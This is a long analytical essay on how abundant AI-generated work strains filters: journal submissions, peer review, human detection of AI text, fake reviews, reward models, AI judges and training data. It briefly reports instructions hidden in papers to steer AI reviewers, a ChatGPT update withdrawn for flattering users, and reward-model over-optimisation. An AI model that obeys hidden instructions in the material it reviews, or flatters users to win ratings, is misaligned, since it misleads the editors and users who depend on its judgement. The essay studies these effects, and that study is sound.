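A submission fee can deter weak work because weak work has less chance of earning the money back. If a careless AI story has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $480, submitting it earns 48 cents on average, which is less than a $1 fee. A good writer with a 1 in 50 chance would earn $9.60 on average, well above the fee. But a dollar is a larger sum for a writer in a poor country, and a writer may have to pay it at 20 magazines. The fee would also need to be much higher at a scientific journal. If a publication is worth $5,000 to someone's career and a junk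 paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a fee below $250 won't deter it.

Quotas work best when a few people submit a great deal. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health limited each scientist to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Quotas do little when many people each submit one or two items, which is closer to what Clarkesworld faced.

Endorsements and closed lists take little of an editor's time but rely on reputations that newcomers don't have. Endorsers can still help a newcomer, as long as they read the work and have something to lose by approving junk. A closed list helps only people already on it, and the magazine gives up the chance of an unexpected success from an unknown writer.

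A lottery treats everyone equally but leaves good work unread. Suppose a publisher gets 3,000 manuscripts, 100 of them good, and can read only 1,000. If it picks those at random, it will read about 33 of the good ones. Lotteries make more sense after an initial check. The British Academy, for example, has used one to choose among grant applications that its reviewers had already judged good enough, so the reviewers didn't have to rank proposals of similar merit.

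Journals could also require authors to review other submissions, as many machine-learning conferences already do. Torres describes MoltJournal, an experimental server where AI agents may submit papers only after writing reviews that an editor considers adequate. Such a requirement makes reviewing capacity grow with submissions, but authors who submit AI-written papers can submit AI-written reviews too.

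### What AI pre-screening might filter out

AI screening costs little enough for journals to use it on almost any number of submissions. How much time it saves depends on what it screens for. If a journal receives 1,000 flawed papers and 3,000 correct but trivial ones, catching a tenth of the flawed papers saves 100 reviews, while catching a tenth of the trivial ones saves 300. Bichler and Gopal therefore expect tools that assess importance to become more valuable as AI-generated papers become more reliable. But importance is harder to assess than correctness, and editors could miss the tools' mistakes unless they regularly read some of the rejected papers.

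*AI-Augmented Research* models a subtler danger, in which AI reviewers prefer papers that agree with AI. Suppose AI systems are wrong about some question, and 30 of 100 papers simply repeat their answer. Another 70 come from careful researchers, who are right 80% of the time. That makes 56 correct papers and 44 wrong ones, so most of the literature is right. If AI reviewers accept every paper that agrees with them but only half of those that disagree, the journals will publish 28 correct papers and 44 wrong ones. A reader of the journals would then take the AI's mistake for the consensus. More generally, the published majority is right only if

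s < 1 − 1 ÷ (q(1 + r))

where s is the share of papers that repeat the AI's answer, q is how often careful papers are right, and r is the share of dissenting papers that the reviewers accept. In the example, this limit falls from 37.5% without review to about 17% with it. Human editors who overrule the AI when a dissenting paper has good evidence would raise r and reduce the problem.

### Referees who use AI

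Some conferences have tested AI as an assistant to human referees. At ICLR in 2025, an AI tool read about 20,000 randomly chosen draft reviews and privately suggested to referees how to make vague comments more specific. About 27% of the referees who received suggestions revised their reviews, and people who compared the two versions without knowing which was which usually preferred the revised one. The tool gave referees more work and didn't noticeably change which papers the conference accepted.

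Asking AI for a verdict is riskier. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, cites a study in which review recommendations for the same papers varied by a factor of six between models, so a paper's acceptance could depend on which model the referee used. Authors can also manipulate these reviews, and Torres mentions cases in which they hid instructions to AI reviewers in the figures of published papers.

Many referees use AI in their reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had written or substantially changed between 7% and 17% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. In late 2025, the detection company Pangram judged 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference to be fully AI-generated. At that rate, a paper with four independent reviews has about a 61% chance of getting at least one that is fully AI-generated. Authors and editors might then think that four experts had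 read the paper when only three had.

Bans on referees using AI are hard to enforce. In a *Nature* article summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 023*, Xuegong Zhang argues that nobody can monitor them and that journals should provide AI support while holding referees accountable. But in 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML caught some referees by hiding instructions in the papers it sent them that made AI-written reviews include telltale phrases. It rejected nearly 500 papers linked to referees who had agreed not to use AI but did. Hiding instructions this way catches referees who give the whole file to an AI system, but it can miss those who type in their own summary of the paper.

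### Has accepted work got worse?

Some evidence suggests that referees are letting through mistakes they should have caught. The AI-detection company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025 and found that 51 of them, about 1%, cited works that don't exist. An invented reference suggests that neither the authors nor the referees checked it, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

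Other evidence suggests that screening still works. Editors at *Organization Science* rejected many of the mostly AI-written papers, and in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, elaborate prose didn't help AI-assisted papers get published. Clarkesworld published Naomi Kritzer's "Better Living Through Algorithms" in May 2023, two months after it reopened to submissions, and the story won a Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. One winner is a poor guide to the average story, but the flood of submissions evidently didn't stop the magazine from finding excellent work.

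Peer review was already unreliable before ChatGPT. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers, and one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. An invented reference or a trivial paper in a journal is therefore not enough to show that AI has made screening worse.

The greater danger may be that tired editors now reject good work, which readers then never see. The average quality of published papers doesn't measure this loss, and Bichler and Gopal point out that it can even rise when delays drive some genuine authors away. A journal could measure the loss by giving experts random samples of accepted and rejected papers from before and after 2022, without telling them the decisions. If the later rejections contained more good papers, screening would have got worse, even if the journal looked as good as before.

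## Can people still judge the work themselves?

Comparing accepted and rejected papers would reveal a loss only if the experts can still recognise a good paper. Readers, listeners and buyers need the same skill, because ratings and reputations start with someone judging a work.

AI makes it important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI made something, and whether it is any good. These abilities don't have to go together. A reader may find a thriller dull without being able to tell who wrote it, or enjoy it despite recognising at once that the prose is AI-written.

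### Telling AI work from human work

Most people are poor at telling AI work from human work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested people on text, images or voices. Seventeen of the studies, with 2,285 people in total, did not establish with confidence that people did better than chance. Six, with 916 people, found that they did. Accuracy was clearly above 50% in all three voice results and three of the seven image results, but in only two of the 24 text results.

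The figures for text probably understate people's ability a little. Ramos counted each judge as one observation, however many texts the judge had read, so judges in a study of 20 had to be about 72% accurate to count as better than chance, and judges in a study of eight had to be about 85% accurate. Many of the studies were that small. Across the studies on application statements, essays and research papers, average accuracy was 58%, which is better than guessing but far too low to justify accusing anyone.

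In the best-known blind test for music, 97% of people failed. Deezer and Ipsos ran the test in October 2025, asking 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three songs, two of them AI-generated, and decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer gives no results for individual songs.

If passing meant getting all three songs right, people who got two right also failed. But someone who tossed a coin for each song would still have passed 12.5% of the time, and only 3% of people passed. Listeners may have tended to assume that songs were made by humans. Someone who randomly called one song in five AI would pass about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The survey is therefore better evidence that listeners don't suspect AI songs than that they can't hear any difference.

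Some people can tell AI music from human music when they can compare the two. In *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), listeners heard a human song and one from the AI music service Suno, and tried to pick out the AI one. They did this more reliably when the two songs were similar, and they mostly explained their choices by the singing and technical details of the sound. But people listening to a playlist rarely get such a comparison.

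### What practice changes

People who often write with AI can be much better at spotting it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine people 60 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. The five who often used it for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Those five then read 240 more articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one of all 300.

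The inexperienced group looked for the wrong things. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI does. The experienced group knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed vague, optimistic endings. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since both groups rated their certainty highly, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5.

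But five people can't show how common this skill is among heavy users of AI. Russell and colleagues found one person who did very well, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none after the AI had rewritten its articles to sound more human. This failure didn't show in the group's vote because the others still did well.

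Feedback also helps. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who immediately learned whether each answer was right became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. They had started with mistaken ideas about how rigid and readable AI text is. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that earlier attempts at training raised accuracy only to about 55%, so the kind of training probably matters. Ordinary readers get almost no such feedback, because they are rarely told whether a novel they read was written by AI.

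Skill at spotting AI text can also go out of date. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites an early study in which people's accuracy was 58% with text from GPT-2 but 50% with text from GPT-3. Someone who has learned which words one model overuses may need to learn a different set for the next model.

### Poems that readers preferred

If people could reliably recognise good work, it would matter less that they can't tell who made it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to judge whether ChatGPT or a famous poet had written each of ten poems. Participants were right only 46.6% of the time, and were more likely to think a human had written the AI poems than the poets' poems.

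With more than 16,000 judgements, a result this far below 50% is unlikely to be luck. The journalist Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and misread what it meant. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

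In a second experiment, new participants rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion and rhythm. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* is a critique of those AI poems by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024). Davis and the participants may both be right by their own standards, because an easy poem can please more people than a difficult one without being better.

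This gap between popular and expert taste is much older than AI. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the poets' names and found that they often praised weak poems and dismissed good ones. Many readers have probably always relied on poets' names and editors' choices to decide which difficult poems deserve a second reading.

### Trained writers against AI

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using prose by 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The same writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without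 knowing which was which.

In the first round, the models worked from the same instructions as the writers, which included 20 sample excerpts. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works.

The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. A value above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage. Odds ratios can make a preference look stronger than it was, so the table also gives the approximate share of readers who chose the AI passage.

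| Comparison | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, ordinary prompting | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Match to the author's style, ordinary prompting | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Match to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

Experts and general readers disagreed about the quality of ordinary AI prose, but both groups preferred the fine-tuned prose. Fine-tuning also made AI prose harder to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages from the first round but only 3% from the second. In the first round, experts liked passages less when they scored as more AI-like, partly because those passages contained more clichés. This effect was much weaker among general readers.

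In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons people gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery, and how these served the passage's meaning.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on each author's complete works, while the writers had 20 excerpts. The writers were also imitating someone else and following detailed instructions about the content, so the test can't show how they would have done with their own stories. A 450-word passage doesn't test plot or pacing either. But much stronger models have come out since the 2024 ones used in the test, so the experts' dislike of ordinary AI prose may be out of date.

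General readers hardly agreed about which passage in a pair was better written. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.08 for ordinary AI prose, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. A large crowd can overcome random disagreement. If each reader has a 57% chance of choosing the better of two novels, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 readers will be right about 92% of the time. But if most readers share a bias, such as preferring easy prose to original prose, asking more of them won't correct it.

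A New York Times quiz gave a similar but weaker result. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. FlowingData (2026) objects that the passages were short and isolated, so they didn't require the writer to stay coherent for long.

### Pictures and songs

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers which ones people had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60%, and the two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were both by AI.

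People also tended to believe that a person had made their favourite picture. They called it human 77% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human 55% of the time. The pattern was similar whether AI or a person had made the favourite. AI pictures made up 47% of favourites among the people most hostile to AI art and 60% among its greatest admirers. In every group, from the most hostile to the most admiring, between a third and two-fifths of people had a favourite that was made by AI but that they thought was human.

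Chen and colleagues offer two main explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person did. Read favours the first explanation for quizzes about writing, so he thinks people's stated preferences partly reflect their guesses about who wrote the text. The existing data can't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

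These contests also reveal little about the average AI picture. People who make AI art had submitted the AI pictures, and the human ones were well-regarded works, so both groups were already filtered. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* likewise found that viewers preferred AI images to a selection of human-made ones, but a different selection might have reversed the result. Such studies show that good AI pictures can compete with good human ones, but they don't test whether a buyer can find good pictures among thousands of careless ones.

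The wording of the question matters too. *Melody or Machine* (2025) reports that songs from some AI systems beat human songs in blind votes, but the voters were choosing which song sounded more "realistic", which may not be the one they found more interesting.

### What an AI label does to ratings

Researchers isolate the effect of an AI label by showing everyone the same work and telling only some people that AI made it. In studies of writing, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) initially found no meaningful effect. The same team then ran 16 experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, and found that an AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average (Michigan Ross, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*).

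Most of the experiments used texts by ChatGPT, but the team's *Online Appendix* describes one that used five prize-winning stories by people. Readers rated these stories lower when they were labeled as written by AI. Ratings fell by almost exactly the same amount when the stories were labeled as written by a person with AI, so honestly disclosing modest help could hurt a writer as much as being falsely accused of having AI write the whole story.

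Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable drop in ratings for stories labelled as AI. They showed 254 people one of two short AI stories, labelled as human, as AI, or not at all. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. This drop of about 4% is close to the 6.2% in the larger set of experiments, and the study was too small to distinguish such a drop from chance, so the two results are compatible.

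The label had a much larger effect on how much work people thought the story took. They typically guessed about two and a half hours when it was labeled as written by a human and six minutes when it was labeled as written by AI. People who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, though they may have guessed a longer time because they liked it. People with a positive view of AI were about equally willing to recommend the story under either label.

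### Bias or a reasonable interest in the maker?

The argument for calling the penalty a bias is that a label doesn't change the words, so a graceful sentence is graceful whether a person or an AI wrote it. On this view, readers who mark down a prize-winning story because of a false label misjudge its quality. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 qualities, according to Nature Asia. A drop on so many qualities suggests that a general dislike influenced judgements of particular ones.

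The reply is that a work is more than its words. A poem about a dead child means something different if the poet lost a child, and a record-breaking run would mean little if the runner rode a motorbike. People may reasonably want art to come from somebody's experience or to show what a person can do. In every experiment where Raj and colleagues measured how authentic a text seemed, differences in those ratings could account for the penalty. This fits the reply but doesn't prove it, since people who already dislike a text may also call it inauthentic.

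A label can also be reasonable evidence of quality if AI work is worse on average. Suppose a reader expects to rate human stories 5 out of 7 and AI stories 4. After a page, a story seems to deserve a 6. If the reader weighs the expectation and the page equally, the story gets a 5.5 with a human label and a 5 with an AI label. By the end, the reader's own impression should count for much more. If the penalty for an AI label came only from such expectations, it should shrink as people read more of a work.

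Whether the penalty is a bias therefore depends on what people are rating. Readers can reasonably enjoy a memoir less after learning that nobody lived it, but they are mistaken if they think a poem's rhythm has got worse because AI wrote it. Many surveys ask only about enjoyment or overall quality, which mixes these two kinds of judgment.

### What abundance may do to taste

There is much less evidence about how years of abundant AI work will affect people's judgement. Fatigue is one risk. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of AI news text, found that people got worse at spotting it after about 30 items. But the study's figures are inconsistent, so it is unclear how many people judged that many. It reports 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people, an average of about two each, but also a median of 12 per person.

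Research on visual search suggests that people could miss good work more often as it becomes rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An editor reading mostly weak manuscripts might make the same kind of mistake, although a good story is harder to define than a tool.

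Tired readers may rely more on quick cues. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers accused the book of being AI-generated in 4.4% of them. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers cited concrete evidence, such as AI images or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which a person could easily have produced.

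Read suspects that such cues will change readers' taste. Readers already distrust dashes because AI uses them so much, and he thinks readers may come to prefer clumsy sentences as a sign of a human author. AI companies could then train models to write clumsily, and readers would have to look for another sign. This is conjecture, but if it happened, readers would hold careful writers' polish against them.

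Repeated exposure to weak work might make people like it more or tire of it. James Cutting reported in 2003 that students came to prefer Impressionist paintings they had seen more often in lectures. But when Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested the same idea in 2013 with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular artist whom many critics despise, students liked the paintings less the more they saw them. If people respond to AI slop as those students did to Kinkade's paintings, they may become harder to please. Nobody knows whether this holds for novels or songs, or for people who choose what they see.

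The worry that people will lose practice at judging is also mostly conjecture. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some doubted their own expertise. This shows a loss of confidence, not necessarily of skill. Still, an editor who stops trusting their own taste may defer more to sales figures, and a reader who lets an app choose every book gets little practice at choosing.

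## Do ratings, clicks and AI judges still measure quality?

People who don't trust their own judgement can rely on other people's, through ratings, download counts and rankings. These measures were imperfect long before AI, but they matter more now because AI companies train their models on records of what people liked, and the models learn to produce whatever scores well.

### Popularity before AI

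The best-known test of popularity as a measure of quality is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in 2006. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so every song had eight chances to become a hit. They used the first group's choices to measure how appealing each song was to people who couldn't see what others had downloaded.

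In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts, so success was less predictable. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another.

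Popularity was therefore a fair guide to which songs to avoid, but it didn't reliably show which of the decent ones was best. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits, though they may judge the songs well, because success also depends on which songs happen to get early downloads.

Making something look popular can also make it popular. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Most songs kept some of their false success or failure, although the very best recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

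Clicks are an even weaker measure because people click before they have read or heard the work. A publisher could have AI make 50 covers for a novel, test them all and keep the one that attracts the most clicks. The novel would then rise in any ranking based on clicks, even though its text hadn't changed.

### Fake reviews

Sellers were buying reviews before AI could write them. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who use Facebook and other platforms to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google. AI saves them the work of writing the reviews. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator accused one provider of supplying about 100 businesses with fake reviews, using both AI-generated text and reviewers recruited on Telegram (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026).

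Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of all reviews submitted (NewsIreland.EU, *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews*, 2026). In 2024, it removed 4.5 million, which Digital Commerce 360 (2026) puts at 7% of the total. Better detection could explain part of the rise, and the number of removals doesn't show how many fakes remain.

The detection company Pangram checked 30,000 Amazon reviews of 500 bestselling products and estimated that 3% were AI-written (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). Of the AI-written reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. Because so few reviews were AI-written, they raised the overall share of five-star reviews by less than half a percentage point.

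Some of those reviews were probably honest. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* describes non-native English speakers who use AI to get the wording right.

But fakes can do much more harm to ratings of new work. If a novel has five honest ratings averaging 3.4 stars, ten fake five-star ratings lift the average to about 4.5. If it has 1,000 honest ratings, the same ten fakes barely change the average. Readers most need ratings for new and obscure works, where ratings are also easiest to fake.

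Readers can't reliably tell AI-written product reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people judged correctly only 50.8% of the time, and language models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and especially likely to believe fake complaints. Specialised detectors can do well on reviews like those they were trained on. The detector in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) was almost perfect on such reviews but did worse on an outside test.

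Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. This proof is a costly signal, but for an e-book the cost can be very low. If an author pays a stranger to buy and review a $2.99 e-book, Amazon's 70% royalty returns about $2.09 to the author, so the proof of purchase adds only about 90 cents to the cost of the fake review. In Spero's sample, 93% of the AI-written reviews had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, as one would expect from either honest or paid customers.

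AI may also be making it easier to attack competitors with negative reviews. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 to compare the week before and the week after OpenAI released a model or cut a price. Among reviews without proof of a transaction, the one-star share rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and the five-star share fell by 0.46 points. Model releases accounted for most of the change.

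The researchers think businesses were probably using AI to attack rivals, though Trustpilot may just be better at removing fake praise. Dissatisfied customers might also have used the new models to write genuine complaints. The effect is small, at roughly one extra one-star review in 300, but the estimate covers only the immediate response to each release and excludes reviews that Trustpilot had removed.

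### How preferences train AI

AI companies collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same request and recording which they prefer. They then train a reward model, which scores new answers by predicting what people would choose. Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two works have scores a and b, the chance that a judge prefers the first is

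1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Suppose judges give substance a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0.5. A work with substance 0 and polish 3 scores 1.5, while one with substance 1 and polish 0 scores 1. The empty but polished work wins about 62% of the time. A reward model that learns these judges' preferences perfectly will also favour it.

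The company then trains its language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which makes any such weakness more serious. How much more serious depends on how easily polish can vary. Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If substance and polish are unrelated and vary equally, the chosen draft will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above average in substance, compared with 2.5 if the judge ignored polish, so the bias does little harm. If polish varies four times as much as substance, the figure falls to about 1.1.

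Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022 that too much optimisation can reverse its early gains. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter people. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

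### What AI judges prefer

Language models can also judge work directly, which costs far less than paying people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by AI. The table shows how often people and models chose the AI description when GPT-4 had written it.

| Item | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
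|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

Laurito and colleagues treat the gap between people's and models' preferences as evidence of bias, since better writing should have appealed to both. But they had only 13 human judges, with six for each kind of item, and people can be wrong about which description is better. The gap for films also disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. Yu adds in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025) that nobody told the models which descriptions AI had written, so they may not have been favouring AI authorship as such.

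The models don't seem to have favoured their own writing over other models' writing. Each of the five judged text by all five, so *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) could separate a preference for AI text in general from a model's preference for its own. The extra preference for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Żatuchin's company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has an interest in the result, but he used the original study's public data.

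A shared preference is in some ways worse for a quality filter than each model's preference for its own output. A panel of models from different companies would partly cancel out self-preference. But if all the models favour the same style, they will confidently make the same mistakes, and a writer who learns to score well with one can score well with all of them.

Other studies have found some self-preference, but it varies a lot. Żatuchin cites a study of 20 AI judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Żatuchin also cites a study in which rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Some studies also found that models favour other models from the same family by 3 to 12 percentage points. A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points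 out.

AI judges also respond to things unrelated to quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists answer order, length and sentiment as examples. In one of Laurito and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 chose whichever film came first 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this order bias from favouring either side, but the bias still hides some of the judge's real preferences.

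In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues measured how the length of answers affects scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers. One model had a win rate of 23% when told to be brief and 64% when told to be wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42–52%, so this bias is fairly easy to reduce once somebody has measured it. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study and in Laurito and colleagues', and the size of the biases may have changed.

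### Search systems

Search engines can favour AI text even when no one is using them to judge quality. Many modern ones use neural networks to match a query with passages of similar meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites several studies in which such systems ranked AI passages above human ones with much the same meaning. Older systems that match keywords show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

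The preference seems to come from training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) found no uniform preference for AI text before the systems were trained on examples of relevant passages. Training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and answers, shifted rankings towards AI text, and training on AI text shifted them strongly. One explanation is that passages labelled as relevant tend to share surface features with AI writing, so the system learns to treat those features as signs of relevance.

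These were tests of research systems, so they don't show how much Google or Amazon favours AI text. But if a search engine favours it, AI pages will get more clicks because more people see them. A company that treats those clicks as evidence of quality will reinforce the bias.

### Paid raters who use AI

Preference data is supposed to record what people think, but people paid to provide data can have a chatbot do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of workers used AI to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions. Nine of the researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the paper's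 own survey.

Researchers complained most often that AI-written answers were too alike and made their results less valid. Many had warned workers not to use AI, and some had disabled copying and pasting, but neither measure reliably stops it. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers, 57% removed them and 14% kept them and treated them like any other answer.

The survey covers written answers, so the share of raters who use AI to choose between two texts could be quite different. Their AI use would also be harder to detect, because a choice between A and B leaves no prose to examine.

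Raters who secretly use AI could reverse a study's result even if they are a minority. If a third of the raters in Laurito and colleagues' product test had secretly passed the task to the models, the "human" preference for GPT-4's descriptions would have risen from 36% to about 54%, and the researchers would have concluded that people preferred the AI text. A little over a quarter would have been enough to push it past 50%. The effect would have been much smaller for films, where people and models differed less.

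### Measures based on expert judgement

Better preference data can produce better automated judges. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models trained on AI-written passages that professional writers had edited, on the assumption that the edits improved them. On a test of 4,729 judgements of writing quality, the best reward model was right 74% of the time, while the general-purpose language models then leading the field did little better than guessing. The researchers also used a reward model to select from several AI revisions of a text. Nine experienced writers preferred the selected revisions 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the model's scores differed by more than a point.

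Panels of experts can also produce consistent rankings by comparing works in pairs, which many people find easier than giving marks. In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues reviewed 49 such assessments, mostly of students' work. They found that each piece needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would be perfect consistency. With 12 comparisons each, 1,000 manuscripts would need 6,000 comparisons, because each comparison covers two manuscripts. At ten minutes per comparison, that would take 1,000 hours. Such panels are too slow to screen very large numbers of works, but they can check whether a faster filter is working.

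In some tests, AI judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with expert judges of chatbot answers 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But those answers included mathematics and programming as well as writing, and the experts were mostly graduate students. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues tested models on short stories in a study published in 2024, and none gave assessments that correlated positively with those of creative writing experts. Current models may do better, but the contrast shows that an AI judge needs testing on the kind of work it will judge.

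High agreement on ordinary work also doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will stay accurate once makers start tailoring their work to its scores. The works at the top of its ranking will increasingly be those it overrates. To detect this, a platform could have experts compare 200 new pairs from near the top of the ranking each month and keep their verdicts out of the training data. If the experts' agreement with the judge fell from 85% to 75%, the drop would probably be too large to be due to chance, and the platform would need to retrain or replace the judge.

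## Does the flood spoil the data that AI models learn from?

Preference data mostly shapes the last stage of an AI model's training. A language model gets most of its knowledge earlier, by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. As AI text spreads there, new models learn partly from the output of older ones. If this continues over many generations, models can lose accuracy and variety, which is called model collapse.

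### How variety leaks away

Suppose human works vary in one respect and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. A very simple model estimates the average and variance from 100 of these works, then generates 100 works from a bell curve with those estimated values. The next model does the same, using only the 100 generated works.

Rare works disappear quickly. About three in four samples of 100 works contain none that are more than three standard deviations from the average, so the next model usually has no examples of such works to learn from.

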